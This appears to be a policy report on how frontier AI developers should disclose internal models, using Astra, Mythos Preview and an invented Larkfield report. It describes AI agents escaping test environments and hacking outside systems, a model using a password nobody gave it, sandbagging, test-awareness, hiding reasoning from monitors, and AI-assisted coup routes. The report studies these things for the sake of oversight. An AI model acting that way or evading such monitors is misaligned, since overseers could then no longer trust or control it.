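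The step from 45% to 47% gives no advance sign that a model will start solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki, the post's author, expects more new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to pass the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In September he had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

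The most serious technical objection is that loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Developers split text into tokens differently, and using more tokens per word lowers the loss per token. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, says that this makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the file into 1,250 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If the other uses 1,500 tokens, its loss per token is 0.67, and it appears to have passed Pachocki's window. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would fix this, and Manheim reports that OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment was not hard. But different training data would still make comparisons difficult.

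Perplexity also doesn't reflect what a model gains after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. A developer that used perplexity as its only trigger would have had nothing to announce throughout the rise of reasoning models. In a comment on Manheim's post, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on pretraining would leave post-training unrestricted. He also thinks a company could easily worsen its score while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Manheim replies that most other plausible measures are easier to game than perplexity, unless a company sabotages its own score.

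The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. Pachocki's own list of weaknesses, in Mint's *Explained*, includes that no text is perfectly predictable and that smaller gains may bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the lowest possible score, which is unknown. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that no other developer's scores are available.

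Perplexity is most useful for public notice when comparing one company's models over time, and Mowshowitz also thinks this comparison matters most at first. Readers could take a large drop between two models as a sign that something new might be coming, even if comparing the number with another company's would reveal little.

### Arguments for a duty to tell the public

One argument for disclosure is that people have not consented to the risk that an unreleased model will escape or be stolen and then attack their hospital or bank. Telling them would not amount to getting their consent, but they can't object to a danger they haven't heard of. At present they depend on voluntary company disclosures, leaks and occasional employee accounts.

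Public notice also reaches defenders who receive no private briefing. On 4 September, ThaiCERT's *Preparing for Impact* (2026) told Thai organisations and administrators to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks because of Astra's confirmed abilities. Thailand is not in the Five Eyes, and no US law would have required OpenAI to warn it. But the advice came a day after the release began, so earlier and clearer public notice would have been more useful.

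The best-supported argument for telling the public is accountability. After OpenAI publicly said what it would pause and monitor, it had to explain on 1 September why release was now safe. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that if capabilities advance quickly, transparency may be the only way for outsiders to know whether companies are responding adequately. A duty to publish would also help independent evaluators. *Total research transparency would be nice* complains that groups such as METR must justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish, and the duty would shift that burden to the company.

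### Arguments against it

A notice may frighten people about a danger that turns out to be small. This would be a serious problem if companies issued dozens of warnings and later withdrew most of them. But secrecy causes alarm too. After the March leak about Mythos Preview, readers waited twelve days for any test results. A short official notice with a date for the next update would probably have caused less alarm.

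Marketing is a harder problem, because a company that calls its model dangerously capable is also telling customers and investors that the model is very good. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Axios the August news first, as companies often do with product announcements. The September post combined a safety finding with launch plans and called Astra "our most aligned model to date". None of this makes the findings false, but readers had no neutral version to compare them with.

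Ball and Kokotajlo's option of leaving out the company's name would remove most of a disclosure's advertising value, but also most of the accountability, since nobody can check whether an unnamed company paused its work. A fixed form that every company must use is a better remedy because it leaves less room for promotion and still identifies who is responsible.

A short, general notice gives attackers little information, but its timing can help them. On 7 August, OpenAI described its stricter controls as measures it was still putting in place, so it alerted potential thieves to a valuable model before it had finished protecting it. This is a reason to allow a few days' delay, but not to keep the finding secret until launch.

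### A model notice, tried on Astra

Lawmakers should set one short list of danger thresholds for every developer, so that no company can avoid a notice by leaving a danger out of its own plan. The list could cover hacking, chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and loss of control. A developer would publish a notice the first time it can no longer rule out that an internal model has reached a given threshold. With five leading developers and one threshold for each of the four dangers, the public would see at most 20 notices before lawmakers changed the list.

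The capability level that triggers a public notice should be chosen carefully. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as amplifying existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability as creating new ones. A notice at High would come earlier, but High is defined more loosely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, finds the High level for hacking vague and the Critical level extremely high. A reasonable compromise is to notify the public when the developer cannot rule out that a model has reached Critical, because the developer then has to disclose before the evidence is complete.

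The developer would tell the authorities within a day and the public within seven. A week is long enough to tighten security and let officials object to a particular sentence, but too short to make the news part of a product launch. The developer would then have 30 days from publication to confirm the notice, withdraw it or explain why it was still unsure. The table shows what a seven-day limit would have meant for Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September.

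| Event that starts the seven days | Date for Astra | Public notice due | Compared with release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer cannot rule out the capability | 6 August | 13 August | 21 days before |
| Developer confirms the capability | 1 September at the latest | 8 September | 5 days after |
| Developer releases the model | 3 September | 10 September | 7 days after |

OpenAI published on 7 August, six days before the limit in the first row. Its confirmation on 1 September would also have met the 30-day limit, which fell on 6 September. If the duty to disclose had begun only with a confirmed finding, the notice could have come after customers already had the model, so the choice of trigger matters far more than the number of days.

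A notice for Astra might have read:

> OpenAI has an unreleased model, Astra, that may be able to find unknown flaws in well-protected software and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI reached this conclusion on 6 August 2026 but has not confirmed that Astra can do this. Staff have had broad access to the model since (date). Outside OpenAI, (names, or no one) can use it. OpenAI informed (authority) on (date). It is pausing internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules. Organisations that run important computer systems should install security updates promptly and review their defences. By 6 September 2026 OpenAI will confirm this notice, withdraw it or explain why it remains uncertain.

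The blanks mark facts missing from OpenAI's notice. The draft names no benchmark and makes no comparison with other companies' models. It also replaces "cannot rule out" with "possible but not confirmed". The original phrase could describe a 2% chance as easily as a 60% one, so the form should let developers choose only from "possible", "likely" and "confirmed", each with a published meaning.

A developer could challenge this wording in court by arguing that "possible" is a judgement, like those in the climate-risk reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked. The dates, the list of people with access and the steps taken should be easier to defend. Lawmakers could also ask for the test result behind the judgement, unless publishing it would help an attacker.

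Mythos Preview is a harder test of the rule. If Anthropic could not rule out the capability on 24 February, when its staff got broad access, it would have had to publish by 3 March, 23 days before the leak and 35 days before the announcement. But in February it had not yet found most of the flaws that made the model famous. The UK AI Security Institute later showed only that the model could exploit weakly defended systems, so Anthropic might reasonably have said in February that the model was below the threshold. The rule would then have required nothing until the company found serious flaws in well-protected software such as OpenBSD.

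## What should a disclosure contain, and how can it be checked?

A public notice like the one drafted for Astra warns people that a model may be dangerous. Officials who have to act on the warning need a longer, confidential report with enough detail to show what the danger is and how well the developer controls it.

### Four categories of information

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* gives the fullest list of what a disclosure should contain. It covers any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code or generating training data. This includes models that customers can also use.

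| Category | What the developer would report | Main costs the authors weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public ones; scores on a few benchmarks of AI research skill; its share of the computing power that runs models internally; where its abilities diverge from public models | Rivals learn about strategy and coming models; hard benchmarks are expensive to run |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long the model works without human steering; the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how | Rivals learn about workflows; high autonomy attracts scrutiny |
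| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; attempts to fool the monitors; scores on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can follow the model's reasoning | Attackers, or the model itself, learn where defences are weak |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; staff rules; behaviours the company watches for and its planned responses; how it updates its practices; who has access | Weak practices embarrass the company |

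According to the paper, short public summaries and secure private channels can deal with most of these costs. But a company with mediocre governance might still point to a rival with worse practices.

For companies that cannot provide everything on the list, the paper singles out the behaviours the company monitors and its planned responses, the model's differences from public models, the safety mitigations, and the share of training pipeline changes that human experts review. The last is the most useful because an auditor can recalculate it from company logs.

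The paper considers asking how many internal models are in use and how long each has been running, but ranks these questions lower. That seems a mistake, since a dated list of models is easy to compile and the other answers mean little without it.

### From a list to an argument

A regulator could read all these facts and still not know whether the developer thinks the model is safe, or why. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore want each report to include a safety case, a structured argument that the internal use is acceptably safe. The safety case would deal separately with a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses or steals it, and would discuss means, motive and opportunity for each.

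The risk that a model will misbehave depends on its means, motive and opportunity. The means are abilities such as hacking or hiding its reasoning. Evidence about motive includes tests in which the model seems to have an unwatched chance to act against the company. Opportunity depends on what the model can access and how well the company monitors it. Arguments that a model lacks the means will weaken as models improve, and controls need regular attack testing. Motive will probably matter most in the long run, although it is the hardest of the three to measure.

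The developer would have to show only that internal use adds little risk compared with publicly available AI. This standard is practical, but if companies keep releasing more dangerous models, an internal model can look acceptable just by comparison.

Two proposed reporting standards would make evasion harder. A report should give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion, and it should explain any evidence it omits. METR explained such an omission when it said that GPT-5's limited ability to act on its own made some sabotage tests unnecessary. Details of defences against disloyal staff would go into a confidential annex, since publishing them could help those staff.

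A developer would send an update within 14 days if a change undermined its earlier safety case, and otherwise every three months. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants a faster schedule for disclosing how developers use their own AI to develop new models. In October it proposed that major developers disclose whether, and how extensively, they do this, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, connects the proposal with the work of Jay Clayton's task force.

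*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2026, proposes filings modeled on the reports that publicly traded US companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI automates their research. The filings would rely mainly on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI replaced, would only supplement these figures.

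The August plan also defines meaningful human oversight. One condition is that the supervisor's workload allows a real assessment of each action. A person who has to approve 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so a company could truthfully claim that a human reviewed everything and still not meet this condition.

### A sample report

The following report, the company and the model are all invented. Larkfield AI sends the report on 5 April 2027 to a regulator that can ask for outside tests or delay a planned change.

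| Item | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | Heron 4. Training ended on 8 February. Staff have had broad access since 1 March. We do not plan to release it. |
| Access | 1,150 staff. Of these, 22 can use a version without safeguards. No outside partners. |
| Hacking | Built working attacks on 26 of 40 serious flaws that became public after its training. Our best public model managed 6. We allowed ten attempts per flaw, with safeguards off. |
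| AI research | Completed 48 of 80 engineering tasks that take a person about a day. Our best public model completed 28. |
| Biology | Scored no higher than our public model on written tests, so we did not run a laboratory study. |
| Use | Writes code, runs experiments and generates training data. Takes 41% of the computing power we use to run models internally. Half its sessions last more than three hours without human input. |
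| Human review | Made 2,000 changes to our training pipeline in March. Human experts read 460 of them. |
| Monitoring | Caught 87 of 100 acts of sabotage that we planted. Wrongly flags about one session in 200. |
| Incidents | On 9 March the model found a password in a log file and used it to open a restricted database. We discovered this on 11 March. It did not reach any outside system. |
| Outside testing | An independent tester had the model for five days and built attacks on 29 of the 40 flaws. |
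| Why we may be wrong | In 18% of test transcripts, the model wrote that it might be in a test. |
| Planned change | From 1 May, Heron 4 will change the training pipeline without human review. |

The regulator has to decide before 1 May whether to ask Larkfield to delay the planned change. Human experts read 23% of changes to the pipeline, and the monitor catches 87% of tampering in the rest. If the experts always notice tampering in the changes they read, the chance that one change tampered with by a person or by the model itself gets through is 0.77 × 0.13, or about 10%. Without human review it would be 13%.

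Ending human review makes less difference than it seems to, because people already skip most of the changes. If Larkfield improved its monitor until it caught 95% of sabotage, the chance of sabotage getting through would fall to 5%, even without human review. The regulator would do better to make ending review conditional on a stronger monitor than to insist on the present level of review. It should also have an outsider plant some of the sabotage used to test the monitor, since Larkfield's own attempts may be cruder than real ones.

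The hacking result needs a different response. Larkfield does not plan to release Heron 4, so the danger comes from theft or from misuse by staff, particularly the 22 people who can use it without safeguards. The regulator could ask how the company vets and monitors them, and could tell the agency that protects critical infrastructure about any unpatched flaws the model has found.

### The same facts in vague words

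Larkfield could have described the same model without giving the regulator anything to decide.

| Vague version | What it hides |
|---|---|
| "Heron 4 shows improved performance on cybersecurity tasks." | Its success rate rose from 15% to 65% |
| "Experts review the model's work as appropriate." | No person reads 77% of its changes to the training pipeline |
| "Our monitoring detects the great majority of harmful actions." | It misses about one in eight |
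| "We resolved one minor access anomaly." | The model used a password that nobody had given it, and the company took two days to notice |
| "We continue to streamline our development process." | Human review will end on 1 May |

A state would struggle to prove any of these sentences false. The best protection is a form that requires a count, the total it comes from, and the same figure for a public model. Maheshwari and colleagues encourage regulators and industry bodies to produce standard templates. California is well placed to start, since developers already send it summaries. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) says that the state's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world.

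### Facts that arrived late

Two of OpenAI's incidents in 2026, the breach of the Australian health data portal and the attack on Hugging Face, show that even an honest company can file a report with important facts missing.

| | Australian portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | June | 11–13 July |
| OpenAI learns its agents did it | August | 20 July |
| Victim learns it was OpenAI | 10 September | 21 July at the latest |
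| From intrusion to OpenAI's discovery | 32 to 91 days | 7 to 9 days |
| From OpenAI's discovery to telling the victim | 10 to 40 days | A day or less |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A stricter reporting deadline would not have shortened this delay, because the delay was in detection. In the Australian case, OpenAI was slow to detect the intrusion and then slow to report it. Under a 72-hour deadline, the government would have known by 3 September at the latest, a week or more earlier than it did.

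A report that OpenAI filed at the end of June could truthfully have omitted the intrusion in Australia, because the company did not know about it. A good form would therefore have fields for the date of each incident, the date the developer discovered it and the date the developer told the victim. Over several reports, the gap between the first two dates would show how well the company monitors its agents. The form should also require the developer to correct earlier reports.

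On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. The Australian delay is better evidence for that complaint than the Hugging Face attack, because in July OpenAI told the public about its agents' role in the attack within about a day of finding out.

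### Tests that understate what a model can do

Some reports will be wrong because the company wants them to be or does not look very hard. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily verify a report, but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because their published frameworks create a written record. That record helps only if someone later discovers the truth. A company that expects reporting a dangerous result to cause a delay or bad press has a fairly strong incentive to report a mild one.

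The easiest way to make a model look less dangerous is to test it less thoroughly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of building a working attack each time it tries. A developer that allows one attempt reports a success rate of 10%. An attacker who lets it try 20 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, will succeed 88% of the time, since 1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88. Testing with safeguards on, poor tools or short time limits also lowers scores.

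Independent testing is the natural way to check a disclosure. In the sample report, an outsider found more successful attacks in five days than Larkfield had. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers at CAISI and UK AISI non-public versions of the classifiers that screen requests, and the testers also found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests.

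But testers can never prove that a model lacks an ability, only that it has one. They also need time and money. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 before its release, and IFP, a US think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its 2026 funding. A cheaper improvement is to require developers to report how a model's score changes as it gets more attempts. If the score is still rising at the last attempt, the test has not reached the model's limit.

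### Models that behave differently when tested

A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for sandbagging during the 24-hour review before it gave staff broad access. Evaluators can also read the model's chain of thought, but this evidence is weaker if the model was trained on its written reasoning, because such training can teach it to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Maheshwari and colleagues describe at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models this way. Mythos Preview was among the models affected, and Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the incident had changed the model's reasoning.

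The better check is to compare a model's test results with its performance in ordinary work. If Heron 4 solved 60% of engineering tasks in tests but staff logs showed it finishing 85% of similar tasks, the regulator should ask why. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for months, can make this comparison, but outside testers who receive a model for a few days cannot, because they don't see the logs.

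On 12 September Anthropic's leader, Dario Amodei, committed his company to independent evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the commitments that day but urged the federal government to make them enforceable. In the letter four days later, it wrote that the voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The two companies then signed the White House accord, which relies on auditors rather than embedded evaluators. It is not clear from public sources how far either company has got in installing its evaluators or what the evaluators are allowed to see.

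How useful evaluators are will depend on the terms they work under. They can't expose a false report if they need permission to publish or if the company can remove them. Evaluators who spend months among the people they check may also come to share those people's views. The August plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation includes a permanent team of government examiners for each developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The plan would rotate the examiners and restrict moves between examining a developer and working for it.

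### Choosing which tests to report

A developer can understate a new model's gains by running 12 tests and reporting only the four that show the least change, or by choosing a benchmark on which its old model already did well. If the old model scored 96% and the new one scores 98%, the developer can truthfully report a gain of two points, although the new model makes half as many mistakes and may be far better at harder tasks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends two public benchmarks of AI research skill but acknowledges that they may also be close to their ceilings.

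Regulators can reduce this problem by choosing some of the tests themselves and changing them as models reach the maximum score. An auditor could then compare the company's logs with its report and ask about every test the report omits.

The White House accord promises outside auditors but does not clearly assign them to check what companies' models can do or how well the models follow stated goals. The companies' own internal controls are to oversee both, according to the Israeli site ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ*.

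Because the auditor reports to the company's board, directors would learn that management had left out an alarming test, but the regulator might not. An auditor could also confirm that a company follows its procedures (compliance assurance) without asking whether they are good enough (adequacy assurance). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which uses these terms, would always leave adequacy assurance to the government.

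Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators, which Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls a conflict of interest. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes routing the fees through a regulator-run fund and capping the share of an evaluator's revenue that can come from one developer. A low cap would be hard to meet because there are only about five leading developers.

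### Deciding what counts as a new model

If a developer must report each "new" model, it can avoid reporting by calling every version an update. Suppose the rule requires a report when a model is 10% better than the previous version, and the company improves its model by 2% a week. No single update triggers a report, yet after 13 weeks the model is 29% better. If the rule instead compares each version with the last one the company reported, the company must report in the fifth week.

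A company could also argue that its internal model is the same as one it has already released. The scope rule from Maheshwari and colleagues addresses this by covering any internal system riskier than the company's public ones, including a released model with its safeguards removed. But the developer still judges the risk, and outsiders cannot question its judgement about a model the report omits.

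Employees know which model they use every day and roughly when they got it, so a protected whistleblower is the most likely person to reveal an omission. The August plan would let a whistleblower's report prompt a special examination of the company, which is better than leaving the regulator to file the complaint. US protection is uneven. California protects some staff who report dangers, and Connecticut's narrower law concentrates on internal reporting channels and whistleblower protection, according to *United States*, an overview by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft from June, would have banned retaliation nationally, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the FRONTIER Act has no such rule. IFP also wants Congress to protect whistleblowers by law.

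Banning retaliation against whistleblowers does not keep them anonymous. If only 22 people can use the unsafeguarded version of Heron 4, the company will have a short list of suspects if someone sends a tip about it. Many employees also see only their own part of the company and may not know what it told the regulator. The company could solve this by showing staff the non-sensitive parts of its filing, such as the list of models and the dates, so that anyone who had used an unlisted model would notice.

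### Penalties

Penalties deter lying only if its expected cost exceeds the gain. Suppose a false report saves a developer a delay worth $50 million and has a 20% chance of being exposed. The fine would have to exceed $250 million to make lying unprofitable on average. The $1 million maximum in California's law would not deter that developer even if exposure were certain, though damage to its reputation might.

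Raising the chance of exposure to 80% would cut the necessary fine to $62.5 million, so inspections and penalties can partly replace each other. A regulator must also prove that the company knew its statement was false, which is hard when the statement is a judgement about risk. The August plan therefore also penalises developers that fail to keep the required records. Missing records are easier to prove than bad faith, and a company that must keep its test logs has more trouble hiding an unfavourable result.

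The same plan would not penalise a developer solely for a truthful disclosure, and it would protect one that corrects its own filing errors in good faith. A company that discovers in August what its agent did in June could amend its earlier report at once, without first weighing the consequences of the admission.

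## What does a secret capability lead mean for democracy and policy planning?

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them.

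A secret lead is a capability advantage that outsiders do not know about. Until now, most such leads have ended within months because the developer released the model. Staff were arguing about whether to train new models at all, and some favoured keeping the strongest models inside the companies, which would sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. Under this plan, a secret lead could last indefinitely.

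OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training to improve security. In the quoted remarks, neither company disputed that the internal models are far stronger.

Outsiders can't tell how large the capability gap is, because the Axios report gives no test score and no comparison with a public model. Public signs of strength in mathematics include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented with help from an unreleased Claude. The closest measurement is a set of perplexity scores that OpenAI published two days before the report, and these cover only pretraining. On 30 November Amodei confirmed one part of the report, the delay in pretraining. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic has paused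 general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The Axios report is therefore good evidence that the debate is real, but weak evidence of the gap's size.

### The response in Congress

Politicians reacted within a day. According to Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, Senator Mark Kelly asked for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted an immediate pause in advanced AI development, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year. All three caucus with the Democrats. The request most relevant to disclosure came from Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

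Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears a distraction but also said that "we have to shut the labs down" if the models prove unsafe.

In earlier inquiries, members of Congress could name a victim and an event. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats signed letters in August asking the two companies how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (ABC News, 2026) describes similar queries in September. In November, members of Congress had only a news report about models they could not identify, so they had little to ask about and went straight to demanding restrictions.

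### Three kinds of secrecy

How much a secret lead weakens democratic control depends on who knows about it. In a company secret, only the developer knows. In a shared secret, the developer and the president's officials know, but the legislature and voters do not. In a state secret, a government keeps the lead from other governments.

When a company keeps a model secret, regulators, courts, customers and independent researchers cannot respond to it, which leaves the company's board and staff as almost the only checks. The people who spoke to Axios were acting as one of those checks, without any guarantee of protection.

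When only executive officials know about a secret capability, the executive branch can at least act. But Congress cannot fund a response, write a law or question the officials' judgement, and voters cannot consider it when they vote. In NBC News exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg, 56% of voters in the November midterms said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. They voted three weeks before the Axios report. The White House testing framework, with its classified benchmark and unpublished terms, makes such secrecy routine. It also gives officials and the company reasons to keep quiet, since officials may get to use the model and the company may hope for lenient treatment.

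Domestic oversight can survive a secret capability lead if the government informs its own legislature. The secrecy mostly harms foreign governments, which cannot prepare their defences. It also makes agreements to slow AI development harder to reach. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety, but each government would have to wonder what capabilities the other was hiding.

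A model can move from one kind of secrecy to another. Mythos Preview began as a company secret in February 2026, became a shared secret when Anthropic briefed officials, and was no longer secret within weeks.

### How a hidden lead could become political power

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research's 2025 paper, makes the fullest argument that secret leads concentrate power. It starts from commercial motives. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers, so a model that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on sale. Holding it back also keeps rivals from using it. Outsiders would be unable to tell whether a company was withholding a model out of caution or to get ahead.

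The paper then supposes that the model speeds up AI research. It uses an estimate that better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given performance to a third each year. If the model's help raised that yearly gain from threefold to ninefold, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months, since 9^0.5 = 3. Each improved model would help to build the next. Because these gains come from software, the company could make them without building the new data centres that usually alert outsiders.

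A company with a secret capability lead could run millions of AI workers and outcompete firms in almost any sector it entered. Regulators would struggle to keep pace, and unions would have little leverage over a company that needs few people. The company might also acquire abilities that normally belong to states, such as advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis, without elections or a constitution to restrain it.

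The paper describes two routes from there to political power. A government might drift into depending on the company's models for strategic advice and operations, or a few people with privileged access might deliberately seize power. Coups have usually needed many conspirators, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plot, and AI systems could take their place. The paper's account of the methods draws on 2025 work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation. Plotters could build systems with hidden loyalties, hack into automated military systems, develop weapons in secret, or paralyse the defenders before they could organise.

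*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a fictional company whose strongest internal model is known only to the team that built it, company leaders, a few dozen US officials and Chinese spies. The rival government therefore knows about the model while voters do not, which is the worst combination. The public eventually learns the truth from a leak to a newspaper.

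Much of this remains a scenario.

| Step in the argument | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers use their best models internally, sometimes with no plan to release them | Evidence, including Mythos Preview and Model 2 |
| Those models speed up AI research | Partial evidence, mostly from the companies themselves |
| Outsiders cannot see the speed-up | Mixed, since internal scores stay hidden but large data centres do not |
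| The speed-up feeds on itself until one company is far ahead | Scenario |
| Company leaders turn the lead into political power | Scenario, with no publicly known case |

OpenAI's account weakens the claim that a runaway advance would be invisible to outsiders. Free Press Journal reports that the company's pretraining progress accelerated steeply in 2026, and that OpenAI credits this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. As long as progress depends on that much hardware, outsiders will have some warning. The claim would be much stronger if a developer reported the same acceleration with no increase in computing power.

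### Would competition, existing oversight or silence be enough?

Rivals may catch up before a lead can do much damage. Amodei's November essay says that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted in The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. Freedom Bunker reports his estimate that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Models with freely available weights may trail by longer, if Jack Clark's guess of 12 to 18 months after Mythos is right. Amodei was arguing that a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to make the gaps sound small. He also cannot know precisely what his rivals are keeping secret.

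Even if his estimates are right, a lead can stay short in time while the gap in capability widens. Suppose a company is three months ahead and its new model doubles its pace of research. Its rival works at the old pace until it has an equally good model three months later, then speeds up too. By then, the leader has made six months of normal progress and the rival three, so the gap has grown from three months of normal progress to six, even though the rival is still only three calendar months behind. Competition is therefore a good reason not to fear permanent dominance, but it offers little protection against someone using a lead quickly.

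Democracies already keep secrets, and few people think that every secret weapon threatens the constitution. This is a fair defense of state secrets, since US law requires the executive to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of its intelligence activities, but it does not cover company secrets, because no such law obliges a developer to inform a committee.

Legislative control can be weak even where it exists. In July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney after a briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme. He said he could not fully evaluate it, partly because he was not allowed to consult staff or lawyers. The New York Times revealed the programme to the public more than two years later. A senator briefed on an unreleased AI model would need help at least as much as Rockefeller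 did, especially from technical experts.

The remaining objection is that publicity can produce bad law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill from Casar and Sanders that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, a term that lawyers could dispute for years. An Axios article carried in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's own plan "regulatory capture" because makers of small custom models cannot absorb its fixed costs as large developers can.

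Both complaints deserve attention, but secrecy would make the problems they describe worse. Lawmakers who hear alarming claims without figures are more likely to seek a total ban. Regulatory capture is also easier when only the large companies know the facts. Khan warns that a body free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. So far, publicity has led to no law more often than to a bad one. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, Congress had passed nothing in response.

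Some critics distrust the government more than the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who would control its off switch. This is a good argument against disclosing capabilities only to the executive branch, which would move power from one small group to another.

### Forecasts that start from the wrong model

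Government forecasters have to start from models they can test or read about. If stronger undisclosed models exist, the forecasters' baseline is too low, and the consequences differ by field.

Secrecy affects labour forecasts least at first, because a model that no customer can use does not replace customers' workers. The forecast error appears suddenly later on. If companies kept their best models private and sold only services built on them, jobs could disappear while forecasters had no public model to examine.

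Defence planners cannot wait for a model's release before preparing for its capabilities, since a spy may steal the model or a rival may build its equal. They also make choices that have to last for decades, such as which encryption to use. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found an attack on new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, according to Ya Libnan, so existing plans may not need to change, but it worried cryptographers enough for them to form an emergency review group.

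The main danger for budget planning is that a secret lead hides a change in the rate of AI progress. The Congressional Budget Office prepares ten-year budget projections for Congress, and over that period a two-month error in the starting point hardly matters. But if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 2%, the economy would be about 5% larger after ten years than forecast, with large effects on tax revenue and probably on unemployment. OpenAI's acceleration began in 2026, and outsiders first saw the curve in late November. OpenAI's chief scientist now expects that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027".

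### A rule that is out of date on its first day

Suppose officials want outside testers to examine each next-generation model before company staff start using it. On 1 January 2027, the best public model has a time horizon of 20 hours. The rule takes effect on 1 October. Assuming one doubling every four months, the officials expect public models to reach 20 × 2^(9/4), or about 95 hours, by then, so they set the threshold at 120 hours. At that rate, a public model should pass the threshold around 11 November.

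The companies' internal models are further along, by a margin that nobody has told the officials.

| Internal lead over public models | Best internal model on 1 October | When an internal model passes 120 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 hours | 11 November, six weeks after the rule starts |
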